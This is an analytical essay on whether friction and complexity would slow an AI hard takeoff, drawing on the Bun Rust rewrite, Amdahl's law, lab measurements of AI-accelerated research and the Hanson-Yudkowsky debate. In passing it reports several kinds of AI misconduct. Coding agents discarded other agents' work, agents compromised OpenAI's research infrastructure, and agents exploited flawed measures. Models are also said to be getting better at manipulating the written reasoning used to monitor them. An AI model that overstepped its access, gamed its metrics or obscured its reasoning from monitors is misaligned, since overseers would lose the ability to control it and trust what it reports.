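If AI could easily replace old code, its complexity would matter much less. The largest public test so far is the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, which has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He had expected the work to take a small team of engineers a year. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so his account is not neutral.

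He wanted to eliminate one kind of unintended interaction. In Zig, programmers must decide when to release each piece of memory, and a mistake in one place can crash the program somewhere else. Bun had many such bugs, and fixing them one at a time didn't stop new ones from appearing. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects most mistakes of this kind.

Sumner spent about three hours with the AI working out how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. The AI then wrote this up as a guide, and he tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation and two others checked it for faults. The reviewing copies received only the changes, without the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume the changes were wrong.

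Within about two minutes of starting, some agents were running commands that hid or discarded other agents' unfinished work in the same folder. Sumner changed the instructions to forbid those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the project.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished translating in about two days, but none of the new code compiled. They took about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. They then had to get the program's commands working, pass Bun's existing tests, and clean up the code. The tests, which contain about a million individual checks, worked on the new version without changes because Sumner's team had written them in a separate language.

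There is some outside confirmation that the Rust version of Bun works. The software developer Willison (2026) found it in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it was already running on a great many computers in July, when Bun's other users could get it only as a test build.

Changing a program's language affects every file at once. Sumner writes that, until very recently, choosing a language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. Changing it resembles reassigning a codon, Yudkowsky's example of how evolution locks itself in, because everything else depends on the original choice. In Bun's case, AI made half a million lines of coordinated changes in less than two weeks. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a designer can undo choices that a blind process could not.

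But Sumner deliberately kept Bun's design. He wanted the Rust code to look like a direct translation, and he put off making it more natural Rust until after the next release. Any awkward division of work between the parts of the old program therefore probably remains in the new one. The translation also includes sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler's protection doesn't fully apply. In one case, the reviewing model caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice, the kind of bug he was trying to eliminate.

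The tests made the job much easier than most redesigns would be. The new program had to do the same as the old one, so the tests specified exactly what the agents had to achieve. A self-improving AI's successor would have to behave better than the AI itself, in ways that nobody can fully specify beforehand. The AI could still use a method like Sumner's for the parts whose behaviour should stay the same, which may be most of its supporting software. The Bun case shows that replacing such parts can now take only days if good tests exist. There has been little testing at this scale of whether agents can remove a design's complexity instead of carrying it over.

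### From code to trained models

All this evidence concerns programs that people or AI systems edit piece by piece. Training a neural network is different because it adjusts huge numbers of connections at once, each by a small amount.

Much of the erosion in *SlopCodeBench* happens because an agent that has to add a feature tends to squeeze it into an existing function. Training a neural network has no direct equivalent, because a training run doesn't add a special case in one place and leave the rest alone. Measures such as paths per function don't apply to a network at all.

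The closest equivalent to technical debt would be a network that becomes harder to train each time developers modify it. This would matter most in a takeoff too fast for developers to train new networks from scratch. Experiments on networks are needed to determine whether the effect exists and how strong it is, since neither can be inferred from a value of δ for open-source projects.

The findings apply much more directly to the software around the network. This includes the code that prepares data and runs training, the tests that compare versions, and the harness, which manages the model's memory, tools and steps while it works. This is all ordinary code, and AI now writes a lot of it. If it becomes tangled, new experiments will take longer to set up, and their results may be wrong in ways that are hard to spot.

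How much this would slow self-improvement depends on how much of the work is programming. Suppose half the time it takes to produce a better model goes into writing software and half into waiting for training runs. If the software's complexity doubles and programming output falls by 39%, the programming takes about 64% longer, but the whole cycle takes only 32% longer. Faster programming would shrink that delay further. An AI that could rebuild its tools in 11 days might also not let the complexity double.

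## Friction when AI systems do AI research

Besides programming, AI research requires someone to choose experiments, get time on the computers, wait for the results and interpret them. A delay at any of these steps holds up the next model, however good the code is. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this kind of friction will prevent a fast takeoff. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but he thinks the trend will be closer to linear than exponential.

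According to Lambert, recursive self-improvement requires three things:

1. The loop is closed, so models keep improving themselves and producing further models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

He thinks friction undermines all of them because AI can automate only narrow parts of research, extra agents working in parallel add less and less, and people still decide who gets money and computers.

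The third condition is stricter than a hard takeoff requires. In the growth model's example, a thousandfold increase in research effort speeds up progress 126 times, which wastes 87% of the added effort but is still extremely fast. The second condition is also too strict if "bigger" means a bigger percentage gain, since steady exponential growth can be fast enough. To rule out a hard takeoff, Lambert would have to show that the loop's losses are very large or growing, not just that the loop is lossy.

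### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the losses with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Suppose part of a job gets faster while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

- S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.
- p is the share of the original time that the faster part took up.
- s is how many times faster that part becomes.

The slow part still takes 1 − p of the original time, while the fast part shrinks from p to p/s.

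Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a very high value of s. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they don't describe real training runs.

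The table shows what such a speed-up would do for research as a whole. The shares in the first column are invented for illustration.

| Share of research that gets faster | Whole, if that share is 3 times as fast | Whole, if 52 times as fast | Whole, if infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 34 | 100 |

If half of research resembled this task, the jump from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup would make research as a whole only about 30% faster. Once the automated part is fast, the overall speed depends almost entirely on how much of the work is not automated.

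Suppose that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years at the pace people manage without AI. A hard takeoff that took six months would have to go 20 times as fast. With a 52-fold speed-up, AI would have to accelerate about 97% of the work, and even with an infinite speed-up, it would have to accelerate at least 95%. So even a small share of work that stays slow can rule out a hard takeoff.

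Amdahl's law may not impose a lasting limit, because it treats p, the share of the work that is sped up, as fixed, while p rises whenever AI takes over another step. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the blog Technologik, argues that the last 5% of a process, such as taste, creativity or bureaucracy, can limit the speed of the whole. It also says AI might find a different process that avoids the slow steps. Indian drug makers did something similar in the 1990s when they invented much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, though they needed years of trials and regulatory work before the new methods changed the industry.

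If AI takes over the slow steps one by one, the formula implies that research would speed up unevenly. Going from 50% to 90% automated makes the whole process about four times as fast, and so does going from 90% to 99%. The overall pace could rise modestly for years and then shoot up as the last few steps are automated. So this kind of friction might delay a hard takeoff without making it any less abrupt.

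Anthropic has already run into this friction. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review of the code has become a bottleneck, and employees come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### How much of research AI can automate

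Lambert's first friction is that AI can automate only research with a clear, narrow goal. One example is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, which lets agents change a model's training code and keep the changes that improve the model's score. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a personal website, reports that about 700 overnight attempts produced 20 changes worth keeping. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11% and also worked on a model twice as deep. The essay warns that agents given a flawed measure will exploit the flaw.

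Lambert doesn't dispute such results, but he argues that a model with a better score may be no more useful to people, and that the best researchers make many improvements work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one) lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of neural networks, caused excitement but never changed his own job.

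In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a broader task, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

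The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did more than tune code. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't fully transfer to full-sized models. Lambert would expect this kind of failure, in which agents excel on the measure they have but lose part of the gain elsewhere.

Research also depends on judgement about what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked several models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models are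 increasingly good at catching mistakes, but they don't yet have better judgement than the people they work with.

Better judgement also has limited value if every test takes a fixed time. Luuk models this with an agent that picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, the chance of choosing a good one is β + (1 − β)r. A perfect agent (β = 1) progresses about 5 times as fast as a mediocre one (β = 0.1) if one idea in ten would work, but only 1.8 times as fast if half would. Its advantage can never exceed a factor of 10. The model is quite restrictive, since a cleverer researcher could also think of better ideas or find more efficient ways to test them.

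Anthropic argues that judgement matters less than people think. Paradigm-shifting ideas in AI arrive years apart, and between them researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If AI does nearly all of that work, people can spend their time choosing directions, and each can steer much more research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), goes further. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems combine great persistence with ideas from neighbouring fields, and expects AI to master both because it can check its answers and practise thousands of times.

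The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing whether an idea improves a leading model may take a large training run. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes deep learning as largely an experimental science, in which large training runs sometimes surprise the people who planned them. He also says that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than the rest. This supports Lambert, although Pachocki strongly expects the present pace to continue into recursive self-improvement.

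The loop might also work for AI research and not much else. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, difficult contact with the real world. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), AI probably needs new methods to learn as much as people do from a few examples, except in subjects such as maths, where it can check its own answers. If so, automating AI research would at first bring only the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely.

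### Adding more agents

Lambert thinks a company with 10,000 AI workers in a data centre would find it nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and people have to supervise them. A researcher may get a great deal from three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day.

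Current use is far from such numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours, or one agent running day and night for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the figure as one that succeeds.

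The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 worth. We would expect roughly this gap if only some people can direct many agents at once. But jobs also differ in how much computing they need, so the gap may have little to do with skill at managing agents.

Supervision is limited by what managers can handle, and AI could do some of the managing. Lambert expects AI managers to soon face the same problem, though they could also spread agents across hundreds of different problems. Duplicated ideas are harder to avoid while all the agents are copies of one model. In a follow-up to his September essay, which Noahpinion mentions, Naam also argues that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

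Speed avoids some of these difficulties. Patel estimates that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person, and that an automated researcher that never stopped could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person does. One fast researcher doesn't duplicate work the way 50 separate ones might, but it still has to wait for experiments.

More agents also need more chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI says that compute already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

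### Who controls the computers

Lambert's remaining source of friction is that people decide how to use very expensive equipment. He considers it minor on its own, but permanent. Agents can improve small parts of the process for less than a million dollars a day, but he doubts that anyone would give them billions of dollars' worth of computers to run the whole process alone.

OpenAI unintentionally tested this idea in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. For two weeks, it also paused one type of training on the latest models it planned to deploy. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but about 85%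 of the freed computing power went to other models. People can therefore stop a particular line of research within days, although most of the computing power is then used for other work.

How much such decisions matter depends on the length of the takeoff. A two-week pause would hardly affect a six-month takeoff, but it could interrupt one that would otherwise take ten days. Luuk found a similar effect in simulations of an agent that works entirely on computers. Without mandatory approvals, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. With approvals at certain steps, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because both agents had to wait for permission and the faster one had few other delays. This is another example of Amdahl's law, and the effect would disappear if the company let AI grant the approvals.

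Some leaders of AI laboratories want more friction. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Neither seems to expect the natural friction of research to slow development enough on its own.

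Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Many people who expect a lot of friction would also agree, though, since the claim is only that an explosion is possible.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam notes that the company's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading over 90% of tasks but completing none fully autonomously.

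In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did.

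Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that its models, working without help, had an 80% chance of completing a research task that would take a person about 15 minutes. From the models' results on general benchmarks, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to handle tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

That gap probably overstates the difficulty. On a benchmark, the model has to recover from its own mistakes, but a researcher who notices an agent going slightly wrong will usually correct it, even if it could have recovered. The researcher may also have stepped in because the goal changed. Still, agents that need this much help can't run the whole research loop alone, and Naam's evidence for this is strong.

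Naam also estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and Noahpinion lists the lack of any visible acceleration among his main arguments. Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published evidence of an acceleration. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

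The estimate includes unreleased models, which Naam couldn't have known about. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, says that the public models alone could still fit an unchanged pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. It also gives METR's broader estimate of the acceleration in capabilities, again about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from six weeks earlier, found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to the commentary, the system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so the two assessments overlap.

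Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation. The data don't settle the question, because the interval for the speedup extends well below 2.

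Employees reported much larger gains in their own work, and those with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them. If we take the 12-fold figure at face value, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.9 times if the accelerated work originally took up about 52% of the time. This estimate is very rough, because benchmark scores don't measure research speed directly and 1.9 is an average over the year. But it shows how employees could become many times more productive at some of their work while the company's overall progress only doubled in speed.

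The polls also help show whether AI research has reached Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold for acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the capability index. The gain averaged about 9% per point when engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. A rise from a fourfold to a twelvefold speed-up would meet the threshold if the models improved by less than about eight points in between. If they improved by 16 points, the gain would be only about 7% per point. Whether the threshold has been met depends on unreleased models and on self-reports that may be far too high, but the loop could now be much closer to it than Naam thought.

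The acceleration is some evidence against Lambert's expectation that progress would look roughly linear. But a single change of pace could also be a one-off benefit from the arrival of good coding agents. A self-reinforcing loop would require the pace to keep rising.

METR didn't see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent this. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and the commentary says this included their analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders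 with so little of the evidence that they can't check METR's judgement.

### Which frictions come from complexity

Lambert presents his argument as a modern version of the complexity brake, but most of the friction has other causes.

| Friction | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Improving one ability damages others | Complexity |
| Reviewers can't keep up with new code | Complexity and scarce human time |
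| Copies of a model have the same ideas | Duplicated effort |
| Agents and experiments compete for chips | Compute |
| Training runs and tests take time | Experiments |
| Data are scarce where answers are hard to check | Experiments and contact with the world |
| People decide on budgets, approvals and pauses | Institutions |

The first row is closest to the complexity objection because it involves unintended interactions. Lambert is also most specific here, saying that post-training is getting more complicated, but he doesn't measure how fast the difficulty grows. Anthropic's progress sped up while, by his account, models were becoming harder to build. So any added complexity did not outweigh the help from AI, at least over that year.

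AI can also remove some of the complexity it creates. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. According to Anthropic, many employees think Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025 but is now about as good. The company found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website and missed the rest.

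Complexity could also slow a takeoff by making people unwilling to continue. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because the models can do more without writing anything down and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. In that case, the models might still be easy to improve, and the delay would last only as long as developers refused to train systems they couldn't check.

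## Whether intelligence is one mechanism or many parts

The integration claim assumes that sapience comes only from joining many different systems. If a mind depended on one central mechanism instead, a single project could find it and would have nothing to integrate. The longest argument about this was between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in blog posts from late 2008 that they collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a hard takeoff, usually one inside a single project.

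Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought a mind has many parts, as Yudkowsky's "supersystem" does, but they disagreed about where the parts come from. Hanson expected them to accumulate piece by piece across a whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought a few insights into the design of minds could let one project produce most of them.

### Hanson's toolmakers

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance.

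The closest real case Hanson knew was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its inventions never made it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought effective tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

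Hanson had also spent nine years as an AI researcher. In a later post, which the essayist Brian Tomasik quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he wrote that he had never seen one reasonable architecture (a system's overall design) do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered far more.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool makes one activity 50% more productive, and that activity accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team improves by only 2.5%, which may be too little to lead to the next improvement. If the activity accounts for half, the team improves by 25%. Engelbart's tools made it easier to copy and paste, but his researchers did most of their inventing in their heads, which the tools couldn't improve. An AI that redesigns itself can also work on its own thinking.

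Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would not have sustained itself. A small change in how much each improvement contributes to the next could likewise make the difference between a disappointing project and a takeoff. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because discoveries, unlike neutrons, differ from one another.

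This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart as a precedent, but it doesn't show that AI can do without thousands of small insights. An AI with full access to its own design might still need to find every one of them.

### The step from apes to humans

Yudkowsky's best evidence that small changes in design can have large effects came from evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and by his estimate the two species still share 95% of their genetic material. To show how surprising the gap between them is, he wrote a dialogue set before humans existed, in which a sceptic argues that if early humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees will be 95% as good. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought most of the difference between the species lay in their mental algorithms.

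However, he guessed that the difference came from a series of developments, each leading to the next, rather than from a single insight. Modelling other minds improved our ancestors' models of themselves, which helped make language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. If this is right, many modest improvements can come in quick succession when each makes the next easier to reach, and Hanson's small insights could build on each other in the same way.

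Yudkowsky used "insight" differently, to mean knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. He imagined creatures that had separately evolved the ability to add five to a number and the ability to add six to odd numbers. A creature that understood addition would need neither ability. If AI research has many such general rules left to find, a small team could leap ahead of a large community that collects special cases.

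Hanson's first reply to the argument from apes was that useful genes couldn't pass from humans to chimpanzees, but people can copy each other's ideas. When farming spread to Europe, perhaps only 20–50% of the later population came from the invading farmers, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. He asked why one AI's innovations wouldn't spread similarly to other AIs. Yudkowsky answered that a person couldn't install a better cortical algorithm. That is true, but another AI might be able to, so Hanson's question remains open.

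His other reply is more relevant to speed. He thought humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate knowledge that had previously died with its owner. To expect a similar jump, we would need to find something else that is continually lost and could be kept. Expert skill is an obvious candidate, because a human takes decades to acquire it and can pass on only part of it, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model with all its skills.

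Much of the debate was about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly, but he thought the gains would be spread among many developers. It would still be a hard takeoff if thousands of companies together took AI from human level to superintelligence in three months. His arguments against a single project pulling ahead are therefore weaker as arguments against a fast takeoff.

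### How their predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, checks the two men's predictions. Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world that its developers say now holds 25 million of them. Yudkowsky considered it almost worthless, because a program that links the word "Bob" to the word "engineer" doesn't thereby know anything about either. Language models have since overtaken Cyc at almost everything, without using its database.

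Hanson did better on whether AI systems would share improvements. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them, because AI designs in 2008 had so little in common. Most developers later adopted the same basic design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. Yudkowsky also guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996, but progress has depended on enormous increases in computing power. The essay concludes that Hanson probably did slightly better overall.

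Readers disagreed on the main question, whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. One commenter cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Another thought that the main difference was far more computing power, and that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would turn out to have required at most two new ideas.

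Cyc is a more informative example. Hanson was right that a capable system needs vast knowledge, but Yudkowsky was also right that people couldn't supply it by typing in facts, as Cyc's developers tried to do. Language models acquired theirs by training on text. So a mind may need very many pieces even though nobody has to assemble them one by one.

### Services instead of a single mind

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that superintelligent abilities might come from a large collection of specialised systems that does not resemble a mind. He called this model comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A program that translates a book and then stops is a service, however well it translates, but an agent that pursues an open-ended goal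 indefinitely is not.

Intelligence could be an assembly of services, as the integration claim requires, and still improve very quickly, because AI research can be one of those services. In a 2019 summary of the report, Shah describes how automating this research would lead to recursive improvement and an intelligence explosion, possibly before anyone built a single general agent.

The CAIS model has proved less accurate about specialisation. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Drexler's report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. They have instead trained large general models, known as foundation models, and adapted each one to many tasks. Drexler's follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after this change, presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. This fits current practice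 better, since one model can provide many services, but services that share a model are less like separate parts.

Tomasik came to a similar view by studying cognitive science. He had once dismissed AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks", but learned that the brain's algorithms can look just as dumb up close. He concluded that general AI could come from combining narrow programs in the right way. In an essay written mostly in 2014, he argues that a soft takeoff is more likely, mainly because AI has nearly always advanced in tiny steps and depends on hardware and data, which a clever idea can't replace.

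He also cites two arguments about organisation. Anders Sandberg observes that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more areas, so a small group can't easily get ahead in all of them. J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI trying to become a superpower by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, so it would do better to specialise and trade, as people do.

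Sandberg's argument is somewhat weaker when one model can learn many specialities and run as thousands of copies. Hall's argument holds for an isolated AI, but an AI company already buys chips and electricity from the rest of the economy and could concentrate its own efforts on better software.

The argument from tiny steps is flawed because small steps can still come quickly. Tomasik guesses that even human evolution was a soft takeoff, in the sense that no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. But at 20 years per generation, five million years is about 250,000 generations, and small steps over that many generations produced the gap that impressed Yudkowsky. AI could also complete a hard takeoff in small steps if it took enough of them within a few months. Tomasik doesn't rule this out, and he also thinks a human-level AI might take over the world by spreading copies of itself,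 without rapid self-improvement.

### More with less, or more with more

A collection of parts that could do everything might still not count as intelligent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. They think AI researchers use "emergence" too loosely, often for any ability that appears suddenly as models grow. In one example, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

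Krakauer and colleagues call something emergent only if a simpler description can replace the details, as when engineers describe water by its pressure and flow and ignore the individual molecules. A jump in a network's scores is therefore not enough for them, and they want evidence that the network has formed such a simplification internally and uses it. A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello seemed to have done so, because researchers found a representation of the board inside it. But another study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

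On their account, intelligence uses such simplifications to solve a broad range of problems. Their favourite example is the inverse square law, which, with small changes, describes gravity, electric forces and sound. A calculator contains clever methods, but it can't draw an analogy between two of them or turn one into something new. A gifted mathematician does "more with less", while a pile of calculators does "more with more". They think language models have at best shown emergent capability.

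This standard leaves a hard takeoff possible. Krakauer and colleagues expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed ours, as those of calculators already do. A system that greatly exceeded people in nearly all cognitive work would be superintelligent whether or not it used elegant ideas. The standard would matter more if AI research itself depended on such ideas. For example, Anthropic's agents achieved a result on an open safety problem that didn't fully transfer to full-sized models. We would expect this weakness from a system with many capabilities and few general principles, though human research often fails to transfer too.

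In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) objects that most human thinking would fail this test. In a classic experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who divided his army into small groups and sent them to a fortress along different roads. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody mentioned that it was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. In another version, everyone found it after being told to use the story as a hint.

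Experts do little better than other people in unfamiliar situations. Neurologists perform poorly on heart cases, and chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly. When researchers made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt. Kilov concludes that expertise consists mainly of a huge number of learned patterns, and that it looks flexible because the expert has seen so many cases. He argues that if we call this intelligence in people, we should also call it intelligence in an "archipelago of experts", an AI made of millions of specialised modules. This resembles patchwork AGI, though the modules needn't be agents.

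Kilov also thinks luck explains why some scientists keep finding unifying principles. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, he writes, about ten will get at least fifteen heads by chance. The correct figure is about 207, which strengthens his point. But he accepts that the inverse square law and similar unifications are real cases of what Krakauer and colleagues describe. A few such ideas could matter a great deal, because once somebody finds a general principle, everyone can use it.

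Kilov's evidence shows that finished experts are specialised, but it provides much less support for the view that whatever makes them experts is specialised too. The same person could have become a neurologist, a bridge champion or an accountant, and human brains didn't evolve a separate module for each of these fields. The islands in Kilov's archipelago could all come from one general ability to learn. In that case, an AI project could build the learner and give it enough to learn from, instead of designing millions of modules.

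### Strange minds and a single scale

If a mind is a collection of abilities, it may be impossible to say how intelligent it is overall. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. To turn this into a single number, someone would have to list every possible task and decide how much each counts. Any list would be arbitrary, and another equally reasonable list could give a very different result.

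Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman strengths with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier might recognise objects in a wide range of conditions and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think this proves that AI lacks intelligence, since people make strange mistakes too, such as falling for optical illusions. But they expect such gaps to persist, so they think AI is much more likely to have a mixture of great strengths and weaknesses than to outperform people at virtually everything.

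They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can arrange it on a scale. This is a serious problem for claims that a machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, but less so for the definition of a hard takeoff, which requires only that AI become much better than people at nearly all cognitive work. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes, we can compare even a radically non-human AI with people on dimensions such as planning and learning. An AI that was far better than people at 98 out of 100 kinds of work would rank above them on any scale that didn't give enormous weight to the other two.

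Those other two could still delay a takeoff if AI research depended on them. By Amdahl's law, one slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. So it matters whether an AI's abilities tend to improve together.

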